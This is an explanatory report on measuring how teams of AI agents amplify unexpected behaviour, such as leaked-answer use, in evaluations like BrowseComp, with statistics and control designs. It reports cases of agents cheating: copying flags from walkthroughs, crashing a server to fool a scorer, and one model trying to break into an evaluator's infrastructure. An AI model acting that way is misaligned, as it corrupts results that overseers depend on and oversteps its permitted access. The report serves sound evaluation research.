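# How multi-agent configurations amplify unexpected behaviour in evaluations of AI agents

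## Agents, teams of agents and the behaviour that evaluations do not expect

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a code interpreter and reading the results until it gives an answer. Companies and public institutes evaluate agents on tasks whose results they can check. The simplest test gives one agent one task, but developers also run agents in teams, in which several model instances divide a task and exchange messages. A shortcut that a single agent takes once in several hundred attempts may become more common in a team, or may disappear. The amplification ratio is the rate of a behaviour in the team divided by its rate in the single agent.

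### The parts of an evaluation

A task has a fixed input and a test for success. A run is one attempt at a task by an agent or a team. Model output varies even when the input stays the same, so evaluators usually do several runs of each task. The scorer decides whether a run passed. It may be a program that compares the answer with a stored one or executes unit tests (small checks of whether code does what it should), or a second language model with written criteria. The transcript records the model's messages, its tool calls and, where available, its reasoning during the run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses "trial" for a run and "grader" for a scorer, and both words are common elsewhere.

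The guide also separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent may report a reservation that the airline's database does not contain. For unexpected behaviour, it matters more that the outcome can be correct while the transcript shows that the agent copied it from somewhere.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, limits and scoring. As Anthropic points out, a test of "an agent" measures the model and its harness together. Moving from one agent to a team changes the harness but can leave the model unchanged. The same model can therefore have different scores and different rates of an unwanted behaviour alone and in a team, and both sets of results can be correct.

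A token is a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which a language model reads and writes, and the token budget is the amount of text a run may read and write before it must answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a budget of up to 10 million tokens for a single agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. That is more than the model can hold at once, so whenever the text reached 50,000 tokens, the harness condensed the earlier text into a summary. On most questions the agent used less than its full budget, but on very hard ones the larger limit made a substantial difference.

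### One question, two configurations

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) includes a question that suits a comparison: who sits on the boards of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms?

A single agent searches for the list of companies, looks up the first company's board, reads a page or two, notes the names and moves on to the next company. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one in which a single model instance does all the planning and acting in one loop. An agent that stops to criticise its own work still counts as a single agent. It can use what it learned earlier, kept as full text or as a summary, but it can only look in one place at a time. Anthropic reports that its single agent failed to find the answer this way.

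The same question can also go to an orchestrator with three subagents. The orchestrator is the instance that divides the task and delegates the parts, and a subagent is an instance that carries out one part. The orchestrator plans the work, perhaps by splitting the companies into three alphabetical blocks, and writes each subagent a brief with its block, the required form of answer and some guidance on sources. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own working text, and each returns a list of names. The orchestrator merges the lists, starts another subagent if there are gaps, and otherwise answers. Anthropic's team found the correct answers by splitting up the question in this general way.

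In that 2025 system, the subagents could not coordinate with one another and reported their findings to the lead agent. In the team that Anthropic later ran on BrowseComp, the orchestrator had no search tool and could only start subagents, so it never opened a web page. If a subagent takes an answer from a page that leaks the benchmark, the orchestrator can learn the source only from the subagent's message, which may omit it. A reviewer who reads only the orchestrator's transcript has the same problem, because the searches took place in the three subagents' transcripts.

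Kim and colleagues call the arrangement around an orchestrator centralised. They compare it with a decentralised layout, in which every agent can message every other, and with a hybrid of the two. They also test an independent layout, in which several agents work without any contact and a final step joins their outputs without voting or cross-checking. This is still a multi-agent configuration, and it is useful to an evaluator because any difference between it and a single agent cannot come from messages between agents.

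### Unexpected behaviour and unintended solutions

Unexpected behaviour is conduct that an evaluation's designers did not intend or foresee. It does not have to help the agent. Anthropic's early research agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with updates. The last of these problems requires more than one agent. Unexpected behaviour can also lower an agent's score. Anthropic recounts that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

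The term "unintended solution" is narrower and means an answer that the agent reaches by a route the designers did not mean to allow, such as a leaked answer key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses such answers as cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it is implemented, and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. They sort the cases into two categories.

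Solution contamination occurs when an agent accesses information that improperly reveals the answer. Cybench consists of puzzles from past hacking competitions, in which the competitor must recover a secret string called a flag. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* shows GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough of one of these puzzles, searching it for text in the flag's format and submitting the string it found.

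In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. In CVE-Bench, the agent must exploit a particular known software flaw, and the scorer checks the target server for a specified effect. In one task, the attack was supposed to put the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer accepted the result.

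Grader gaming calls for a better scorer, while solution contamination calls for closing off the source of the solution. That source is not always a website. NIST found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had left within their reach. Solution contamination also differs from training data contamination, where the model has already been trained on the benchmark before the test begins.

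Successful cheating was rare in most of these logs. Hamin and Edelman found it in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Attempts were much more common. Every model in NIST's analysis of flag guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, but none guessed correctly.

Whether to count such failures depends on the definition. In NIST's *Background* to the work, the test is the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was off limits. But that definition requires the model to solve the task, and the percentages above count only successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that is meant to reach the goal by a shortcut. In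 one AISI case, a configuration error had made a cyber task impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Because the model didn't solve the task, the case would not add to a count of unintended solutions, yet few evaluators would want to leave it out of a safety finding. A comparison between a team and a single agent has to fix one definition beforehand and apply it to both.

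### Three routes to amplification

A team of agents can show more of a behaviour than a single agent because it makes more attempts, its members communicate, or they divide the work. All three can happen in the same run.

A rare event is more likely to happen at least once when there are more attempts. Together, three subagents searching the web for the same fact are more likely to come across a leaked answer key than one agent making one search, even if none of them is more inclined to use it. Pass@k, a common measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, rises with k for the same reason.

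Instances that communicate can share what they find or think of. A subagent that opens a leaked answer key can report the answer, or just the page's address, to the orchestrator, which can include it in the next subagent's brief. The behaviour then spreads to instances that might never have discovered it themselves.

Dividing a task among agents can let the team do something that no single instance would do. One subagent might identify the benchmark a question comes from while another finds the benchmark's answer file, each in the course of ordinary research. The orchestrator can then combine the two findings to look up the answer, although neither subagent did so.

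A team of agents can make more attempts than a single agent even if its instances never communicate. A matched-budget control is a comparison run with the team's budget but without its communication. If the control shows as much of the unexpected behaviour as the team, the extra budget is enough to explain the increase.

### Teams by design and contact by accident

The teams described so far were built deliberately, but agents can also come into contact across runs that nobody meant to connect. An evaluator with a long list of tasks will often start many runs at once and treat each as a separate observation. If two runs share a folder, a login or a website that both can write to, material from one can reach the other. Such influence between runs that should have been independent is called interference. It occurred in the ExploitGym incident, for example, when agents on separate runs of a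 cyber evaluation came into contact.

When agents are designed to work as a team, contact between them is part of what is being tested, and the right way to measure how much it adds is to compare the team with a single agent and with a matched-budget control. Accidental contact between runs is a fault in the experiment, and comparing averages will not reliably reveal it. The evaluator has to examine the barriers between runs (network access, shared storage, credentials) and search each transcript for material that could only have come from another run. One leaked answer can raise the score of many runs, and a hundred runs that influence one another provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Evaluations of teams need both checks, because information can leak between teams just as it can between single agents.

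### Why single-agent results may not carry over

A model's score can change a great deal when a company tests it as a single agent and then deploys it as a team. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same prompts and tools and matching the computing budget. On financial analysis, centralised teams averaged 63.1% against 34.9% for single agents, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, which sets planning tasks in the game Minecraft, teams of agents working independently averaged 17.0% against 56.8% for single agents, a relative loss of 70%. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so the exact figures will have changed, but with effects this varied, a standard correction is unlikely to predict a team's score from a single agent's.

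The same authors compute an error ratio, the team's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's. This has the same form as an amplification ratio, but it measures task failure rather than unexpected behaviour. A run in which agents cheat successfully counts as a pass, so more successful cheating by the team would lower the error ratio.

The evidence for safety findings is thinner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They offer this as a premise for risk analysis, and they deal mainly with unreliable agents and much less with deceptive ones. The warning is a good reason to test the team, but it does not predict the result. Anthropic writes from experience that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the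 subagents behave. The BrowseComp results point the same way. Anthropic's recheck flagged 11 unintended solutions in the team's results and 3 additional ones in the best single agent's, but these raw counts do not identify a cause. Teams also tend to use far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many.

An evaluator who suspects amplification therefore begins by counting the behaviour in both configurations on the same tasks, with a margin of error. They then separate the effect of the larger budget from any effect of interaction between agents. If an effect of interaction remains, they look for its explanation in how messages spread, strengthen or suppress a behaviour. They must also confirm that runs meant to be separate stayed separate. Next, they search the transcripts for each instance of the behaviour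 and the agent that started it, then correct the scores and the wording of the published result. Confidence in the answer depends on the published cases, which are still few.

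## Measuring the difference between one agent and a team

The clearest published case for comparing one agent with a team is Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 web-research questions. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic revised the model's system card because an improved detection method had found unintended solutions in both the single-agent and multi-agent configurations. Anthropic published the counts of these solutions and the changed scores. All rates, ratios, probabilities and sample sizes for this case are calculated from those figures.

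### What changed between the two configurations

The single agent searched the web, fetched pages and wrote code that called its tools. It had a limit of 10 million tokens, with summaries at 50,000. Anthropic tried several token limits and rechecked only the configuration with the best score.

The team's orchestrator could only start subagents. It had a limit of 1 million tokens, and the harness summarised its text at 50,000 tokens too. Each subagent could search, fetch pages and run code, and had a context window (the text a model can hold at once) of 200,000 tokens. Both configurations ran at the maximum effort setting.

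Moving from one agent to a team changed several things at once. The single agent carried one line of work through repeated summaries, while each subagent started afresh from a brief and could hold more text than the single agent did before a summary. The token limits also differed in scope, with 10 million covering all of the single agent's work and 1 million covering the orchestrator.

It is unclear whether the team ran with thinking, the model's separate reasoning before it acts. Anthropic states that thinking was off for all its BrowseComp scores, but in describing the team it mentions letting the model adjust its depth of thinking to the task. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to keep this setting the same for the single agent and the team, because it could affect how the model treats a leaked answer.

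This kind of comparison measures the effect of the whole change in configuration, which is what a company needs to know when choosing between these two products. It does not isolate the effect of communication between agents.

### From counts to an amplification ratio

Across 1,266 questions, the improved detection flagged 3 unintended solutions (0.24%) for the best single-agent configuration and 11 (0.87%) for the team. The amplification ratio is about 3.7.

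The published scores support using 1,266 as the denominator. When Anthropic marked the single agent's 3 solutions as incorrect, the score fell by 0.24 percentage points, which is 3 questions out of 1,266. If the score had been an average over five runs of every question, 3 answers would have moved it by only 0.05 points. The team's score also fell by 0.24 points when 3 of its 11 answers were no longer correct in a rerun without the leaks.

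These changes also suggest that all 14 flagged answers originally counted as correct, so the ratio includes only unintended solutions that succeeded. It would leave out an agent that looked for an answer key and didn't find one. A team could therefore have a higher count because it tried more often or because it succeeded more often when it tried.

The ratio should appear next to the absolute difference, which is 0.63 percentage points, or 8 questions. The single agent had only 3 unintended solutions, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio a great deal. The ratio would be 5.5 if the single agent had 2 unintended solutions, and 2.8 if it had 4. The absolute difference would change by less than 0.1 percentage points in either case.

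A more serious problem is that the two counts may not be comparable. Anthropic describes the single agent's 3 cases as additional ones that its original detection had missed, but says only that the team's 11 were flagged. If the original method had already caught some single-agent cases, the full single-agent count is higher than 3. With 5 earlier cases, the ratio of team to single-agent cases would fall from 3.7 to about 1.4 (11 divided by 8), and with 8 it would be 1. Any earlier team cases not included in the 11 would raise it again. Anthropic gives neither number of earlier cases, so 3.7, the ratio of the published counts, may not be the ratio of all known cases. Detection errors that differ between the configurations would distort it further.

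### The uncertainty in 14 events

Even if the counts are comparable, 14 events is a small sample. If both configurations had the same true rate, each event would be equally likely to come from either one, like a fair coin toss. Of the 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, 940 have a split of 11 to 3 or more extreme, in either direction, so chance alone would produce such a split about 5.7% of the time.

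The same model gives a range for the ratio. The team produced 11 of the 14 events, or 79%. An exact 95% confidence interval for that share (Clopper-Pearson, calculated directly from the binomial distribution) runs from 49.2% to 95.3%. Dividing each limit by the share left for the single agent gives ratios of about 0.97 and 20, so the counts are compatible with anything from no amplification to a twentyfold increase.

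A common approximation gives stronger evidence of a difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formula for comparing two independent averages, which takes the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For BrowseComp, this gives a standard error of 0.29 percentage points and a 95% interval for the difference from 0.05 to 1.21 points. That interval excludes zero, and the corresponding probability is 3.2% instead of 5.7%.

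The two methods give results on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold because the approximation assumes that the average follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A large number of questions normally ensures this, but here nearly all of them score zero and the result depends on the 14 that do not, so the exact method is safer. Neither result justifies a firm claim that the team is worse or that the configurations are equal. An evaluator who runs both calculations and reports the more convenient one gains no evidence by doing so.

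Both calculations also treat the events as independent. They may not be if one leaked file answered several questions, because a configuration that found the file once could then produce several events. Fourteen events from four files would be weaker evidence than 14 from separate sources. Anthropic does not break the events down by source in its revision note.

### How many questions a rare behaviour needs

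Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. By convention, evaluators often plan for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two separate sets of questions, the number needed in each configuration is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. With the unrounded rates from BrowseComp, the bracket is 0.01098 and the squared difference is 0.0000399. The answer is a little over 2,150 questions per configuration. An experiment of that size would produce about 5 events for the single agent and 19 for the team. With BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, the same formula gives a power of only about 57%.

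Planning on a ratio of 3.7 would be optimistic, because small experiments that happen to show a clear difference tend to exaggerate it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Card and colleagues on this problem in language benchmarks. If the team's true rate were only double the single agent's 0.24%, the formula would require about 9,900 questions per configuration.

Estimating a low failure rate precisely takes many runs, even without comparing it to another rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that, for a fixed relative precision, the number of labelled runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. The relative standard error of a small count is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so an error of 20% takes about 25 events. Observing 25 events would take about 2,900 questions at the team's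 rate and about 10,500 at the single agent's rate.

Evaluators can reduce the cost by measuring the behaviour under conditions that make it more common and then estimating the rate under normal conditions. The same paper develops such a procedure, but warns that simply extending a hand-fitted curve into the range where the behaviour is rare would be reckless. Comparing configurations is harder still, because the trend would have to hold for both the single agent and the team.

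Many experiments will produce no events in one configuration, which makes the ratio undefined or zero. The absence of events does not show that the behaviour is impossible. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), an audit of tool-use tests, one kind of task had an exact success probability of 1 in 70, yet 256 independent attempts produced no success, which happens about 2.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, gave an interval of zero width because every resample contained only failures. The Wilson interval, a formula that allows for events not yet seen, extended to 1.48% and so included the true rate of 1.43%.

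The rule of three gives a quick upper limit. As *Bellman Language Models* (2026) explains, if n independent runs produce no events, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below 3/n. For 256 runs the limit is 1.17%, which is below the true rate in the example above, so the limit failed there, as a 95% limit does about one time in twenty. For 1,266 questions the limit is 0.24%, so a configuration with no unintended solutions on BrowseComp could still have the true rate that the published count implies for the single agent. The rule assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance, and it is only approximate for someone who checks after every run and stops when convenient.

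### Comparing the configurations question by question

Both configurations answered the same questions, but the calculations so far treat them as if they had answered different ones. Only some questions have a leaked answer on the web, and a question with an easily found leak is a risk in both configurations. Comparing the two configurations question by question removes some of this shared variation.

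Miller recommends taking the difference between the two results on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. This reduces the variance of the comparison by twice the covariance between the configurations, divided by the number of questions. The reduction is large when both configurations tend to have events on the same questions and disappears when their events are unrelated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a result by Wang that a paired analysis can be several times more powerful than an unpaired one.

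For a yes-or-no outcome, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* names McNemar's test as the paired method. The test ignores questions on which the configurations agree, whether both had an event or neither did. It asks whether the remaining questions favour one configuration more than a fair coin would. For BrowseComp, the result depends on how many of the single agent's 3 questions were also among the team's 11:

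| Questions flagged in both | Only in the team | Only in the single agent | Two-sided probability if rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 3 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |

All four rows are calculated from the published totals and are consistent with what Anthropic reported. Anthropic did not publish the overlap, so nobody outside the company can tell which row is right. If the overlap were complete, the evidence for a difference would be much stronger, and the number of questions needed for 80% power would fall from just over 2,150 to about 1,230, which BrowseComp is large enough to supply. Pairing would gain almost nothing if there were no overlap. Evaluators can make the paired analysis possible by publishing four counts: questions flagged in both configurations, only in the team, only in the single agent, and in neither.

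### Repeating questions and adding new ones

BrowseComp has fewer than 2,150 questions, so an evaluator who wants more data has to find new questions or repeat the old ones. Running each question twice in each configuration would produce 2,532 runs per configuration. A repeat would be as informative as a new question if every question carried the same small risk of the behaviour. But if the behaviour occurred only on 11 questions with a leak that the team always finds, it would appear on the same 11 questions in the second run, which would add no information.

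Miller separates the variation that comes from the choice of questions from the variation between runs of the same question. Repeating questions reduces only the second. In his worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to very hard, collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The balance between the two sources will be different for rare behaviour, and an evaluator can estimate it by running a sample of questions several times.

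To account for the repeats, the evaluator also has to average the runs of each question before calculating the standard error across questions. Treating all 2,532 runs as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Miller shows how large this kind of error can be on DROP, a reading benchmark in which many questions share a passage. Taking these groups into account raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026) offers a software library that uses decades-old statistical methods for paired comparisons and repeated answers.

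How much repeats help also depends on what the result is meant to describe. NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to unexpected behaviour. By repeating these 1,266 questions, an evaluator can estimate how often a team finds leaked answers on them as precisely as the budget allows. An estimate for web research in general needs a wider interval because it must also account for the choice of questions. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

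An evaluator who has repeated the runs can check for noise by comparing two batches from the same single-agent configuration as though they came from different configurations. If such batches often differ by as much as the team differs from the single agent, the comparison is too noisy to support a conclusion about teams. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind, on two samples of the same model.

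### How the unit changes the answer

The BrowseComp ratio counts affected questions, but there are several other things to count in a team run. In an invented example, an orchestrator starts four subagents to work on one question. Together the five agents use 1.6 million tokens and make 100 tool calls, and two of the subagents each open a leaked answer key. In the same example, a single agent working alone on the question uses 400,000 tokens, makes 40 tool calls and opens the key once.

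| Unit | Team | Single agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions affected | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Events per question | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Events per agent | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Events per million tokens | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Events per 100 tool calls | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

From the same transcripts, a developer could truthfully report that the team doubled the behaviour, halved it or left it unchanged.

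The share of questions affected is the right unit for a benchmark score, because each question contributes one result however many agents worked on it. Customers can also use this share to see how often the system will return an affected answer to a task. This makes it the best default for an amplification ratio, though it includes the effect of a team having more attempts at each question.

The number of events per question matters when each event can do harm. For example, two attacks by agents on a server outside the test are worse than one, even if both happen in the same run.

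A rate per agent comes closer to measuring whether an instance becomes more prone to the behaviour inside a team. It should include only agents that could have shown the behaviour. An orchestrator without a search tool cannot open a web page, so it should be left out, which raises the team's rate in the invented run from 0.4 to 0.5. Even then, a subagent with a short assignment has less opportunity to show the behaviour than a single agent that does the whole task.

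Tokens measure how much computing a configuration used, so a rate per token helps forecast how many events a given budget will produce. A rate per tool call is closer to a rate per opportunity. For leaked answers, the evaluator would count searches and page fetches, because a call that only does arithmetic cannot find an answer key. If a team opens more leaked pages overall but no more per fetch, wider searching may account for the increase.

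Whatever the unit, uncertainty should be calculated across questions. In the invented run, the second subagent might have learned of the key from the first. Counting both events as independent evidence would then make the interval too narrow.

For BrowseComp, rates can be calculated only per question or per answer. Anthropic reports neither the number of subagents nor their total tokens, and the token limits cannot substitute for actual use because the single agent used less than its full allowance on most questions. The two rates per token would be equal if the team used about 3.7 times as many tokens as the single agent.

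That figure is plausible, since token figures from Anthropic's 2025 research system imply that a team used about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. These come from a different system and other tasks, so they are weak evidence about BrowseComp. But they show that the rate per question can be higher for a team even if the rate per token is unchanged.

Another measure is the share of answers first scored as correct that came from unintended solutions. The original scores imply 1,063 correct answers for the single agent and 1,099 for the team, so the shares are 0.28% and 1.00%, a ratio of 3.5.

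### What to decide before the first run

An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion, because so many of the options are defensible. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the method and aims before collecting data. It formally excludes tests of agents and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but says that many of its practices also apply to agents. Four decisions matter most when comparing one agent with a team.

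1. The definition of the behaviour must be precise enough for two reviewers to classify the same transcript in the same way. For a leaked answer, the evaluator has to decide whether searching for it, opening it and submitting it each count, and whether a failed attempt counts. The *Best Practice* document advises measuring such components separately, which would allow someone to see whether a team tries more often or only succeeds more often.

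2. The main unit should follow from the decision that the result will inform. Other units can appear beside it, provided that the evaluator named the main one in advance. The harness must record tokens and tool calls for every agent, including the subagents, or the alternative rates will be impossible to calculate later.

3. Both configurations need a full specification: model version, tools, instructions, token limits, effort, blocked websites and the greatest number of subagents. If the evaluator tries several versions of either configuration, the choice between them should use questions that do not appear in the final comparison. On a live web, it is also sensible to run the two configurations in the same period, since a leaked page may appear or vanish between one week and the next.

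4. The number of questions and repeats should come from a power calculation for the smallest difference that would change a decision. A small pilot can supply the rough rates for the formula and show whether the logs are complete. Its runs should stay out of the final count, and the evaluator should not add repeats merely because an early result falls just short of significance.

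## Separating a larger budget from an effect of interaction

Even if the BrowseComp ratio of about 3.7 is accurate, it does not show that the agents influenced one another. Agents that never exchanged a message might have produced the same increase by making as many attempts as the team.

### What more attempts would produce on their own

Suppose that a run shows the behaviour with probability p, and that k runs of the same task cannot affect one another. One run avoids the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all k runs avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of them shows it is therefore

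1 − (1 − p)^k

This is pass@k with the unexpected behaviour counted instead of success. When p is small, the result is close to k times p, so four attempts are almost four times as likely as one to produce the behaviour.

The BrowseComp rates were 0.24% for the single agent and 0.87% for the team. Solving the formula for k with the unrounded rates gives about 3.7, so a team that did the equivalent of 3.7 independent attempts at each question would reach 0.87% without any interaction. Without figures for how many tokens or searches the team used, the ratio of the two rates is not evidence of interaction.

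The number of subagents does not give the value of k. *Bank-World* (2026) uses a related statistic, the probability that k new attempts all succeed, and states that the attempts must be independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration. Its attempts are repeated runs of the same banking task, whereas subagents usually work on different parts of a question. Three subagents may therefore amount to fewer than three attempts at the whole question, or to more if each searches widely.

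The formula also counts an event if any attempt shows it, while the BrowseComp counts cover only submitted answers. Four isolated agents produce four answers, and only one can be submitted. If the evaluator picked one at random, the submitted answer would come from a leak as often as a single agent's answer does, regardless of the number of agents. The full increase appears only if the selection step always prefers the leaked answer. That is plausible on a hard question, where one agent has found an answer key and the others report failure, but a majority vote could discard the leaked answer. An evaluator can avoid the problem by separately counting how often any agent opens a key and how often the final answer relies on one.

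### Why the formula overstates the increase

The calculation above gives every question the same risk. In practice, some questions have an answer key that is easy to find and many have none. Suppose that 1% of questions carry all the risk, with a 23.7% chance of the behaviour in each run. The average rate for a single run is still 0.24%. After four attempts, 66.1% of the risky questions will have shown the behaviour (1 − 0.763^4), which is 0.66% of all questions. Applying the formula to the average rate gives 0.94%.

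The difference arises because further attempts on a risky task often repeat an event already counted, and further attempts on a safe task add nothing. More attempts could never push the rate above 1%, and reaching the team's 0.87% would take about 7.5 attempts instead of 3.7.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which deals with spending a fixed computing budget on repeated attempts, gives the correct method, which is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)^k for each task and then average the results. Because the curve flattens as p rises, this average can never exceed the value that the simple formula gives for the average p. An evaluator who uses the simple formula instead of a real control therefore attributes too much to the budget and may miss an effect of interaction. In the example, a team that did the work of four attempts and had a rate of 0.87% would exceed the 0.66% that its attempts explain but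 fall below the formula's 0.94%.

Results on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites such as online shops, show how large the error can be. Anthropic reports how often Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in up to five attempts. The predictions in the last column use its single-attempt success rate of 68.0%.

| Attempts | Observed success | Predicted if all tasks were equally hard |
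|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 96.7% |
| 4 | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 74.0% | 99.7% |

The first two rows imply that after one success the model solved the same task again 94.6% of the time, and that after one failure it succeeded on the next attempt 11.6% of the time. It solved most tasks either reliably or rarely, so repeated attempts at a task cannot be treated as independent draws at the average success rate. These figures are for ordinary success, which is common, so they do not measure how concentrated a rare behaviour is.

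An evaluator can measure the concentration by running the single agent N times on each task. If C of those runs show the behaviour, the estimate for k attempts is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one event:

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

If an event occurs in one of ten runs, 40% of the possible groups of four runs contain it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this estimator as unbiased, but warns that a task with no observed events gets an estimate of zero for every k, even if its true risk is above zero. When the behaviour is rare, most tasks will have no observed events. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) addresses the same problem for ordinary success by fitting a distribution of success rates to the observed results, including the share of tasks whose rates are too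 low to measure. Predictions for many more attempts than the evaluator has run depend heavily on the shape of that distribution, so running at least as many attempts as the agent team's budget would allow is safer.

### Four configurations that separate the causes

A controlled comparison runs the same tasks in four configurations:

1. The normal single agent has the budget that a single-agent evaluation would usually allow.
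2. The large-budget single agent can use as much as the whole team.
3. The isolated agents divide the team's budget among themselves and cannot communicate. A rule chosen in advance pools their results.
4. The full team has its orchestrator, subagents and messages.

The large-budget single agent and the isolated agents are both matched-budget controls. Evaluators need both because the same budget allows either one long search or several separate ones, and these may lead to different behaviour.

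| Comparison | What the difference estimates | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Team and normal single agent | Total effect of using the team | Nothing in the budget needs correcting, but the cause stays unknown |
| Large-budget and normal single agent | Effect of letting one agent work longer | Early stopping, longer text, more summaries |
| Isolated agents and normal single agent | Effect of several separate attempts | Pooling rule, smaller budget for each agent |
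| Isolated agents and large-budget single agent | Effect of splitting the same budget | Context length, pooling rule |
| Team and isolated agents | Combined effect of messages, division of the task and the orchestrator | Different prompts, roles and checks |

The earlier example with concentrated risk illustrates the arithmetic. If the rate is 0.24% for the normal single agent, 0.66% for four isolated agents and 0.87% for the team, separate attempts account for 0.42 percentage points of the increase and everything else about the team accounts for 0.21. As ratios, the separate attempts multiply the rate by 2.8 and the rest of the team multiplies it by 1.3, for a combined factor of 3.7. The factor for the rest of the team can also be below 1, because members who check one another's work may suppress a behaviour that isolated agents would show.

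Comparing the team with isolated agents mixes the effect of communication with the effect of dividing the task. In a typical team, the orchestrator gives each subagent a different part of the question, while isolated agents usually all receive the whole question. To separate the two effects, an evaluator can add a configuration in which the orchestrator writes all its briefs at the start, the subagents work without further contact, and a fixed step joins their reports. This keeps the division of the task but prevents one subagent's discovery from reaching another.

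If each isolated agent has the same prompt, tools and budget as the normal single agent, the evaluator can build that control by grouping repeated single-agent runs. This does not work if the team's subagents have shorter limits or different instructions, because the control would then differ from the team in more than communication.

### What can still differ at the same budget

"Budget" can refer to tokens, model calls, tool calls, money or time, and configurations matched on one of these can differ widely on the others. Kim and colleagues compared agent architectures with total reasoning tokens matched at an average of 4,800 per trial. But the single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the independent agents 11.4, the centralised team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. If each turn is a chance to open a leaked file, the hybrid team had about six times as many chances as the single agent. For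 unintended solutions found on the web, it is better to match searches and page fetches than tokens.

Per-agent token limits can also hide a larger total budget. In DeepSearchQA, another of Anthropic's search evaluations, the orchestrator and every subagent could each use up to 3 million tokens. An orchestrator with three subagents could therefore use 12 million, more than the 10 million allowed in the largest single-agent runs. The team scored 92.5% and the best single agent 91.3%, a gap small enough that the difference in tokens could easily explain it.

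Early stopping creates the opposite problem, since a single agent may not use all of a large budget. On BrowseComp, the harness showed the model its token limit, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 improved when that limit rose, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Evaluators should therefore match what the agents actually use, usually by running the team first, recording its use on each task and setting the control's budget to match.

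Context length is harder to equalise. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent should do at least as well as a team on the same budget. The agents' messages are derived from the full text that a single agent could read, and processing that text cannot add information about the correct answer. An ideal reader of the full text therefore makes no more errors than an ideal reader of the messages. The guarantee does not hold if the model overlooks or confuses material in a long text, because a well-organised message may then be more useful than the original.

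Their argument applies less directly to a web-research team. A subagent that opens a new page obtains information that was never in the single agent's text, so its message does more than condense that text. The argument also concerns the best achievable accuracy, whereas an evaluator of unexpected behaviour wants to know what the model tends to do. Still, it identifies a real confound. When the harness condenses the text of a large-budget single agent, the agent may lose an answer key that it found early, or the instruction not to use one.

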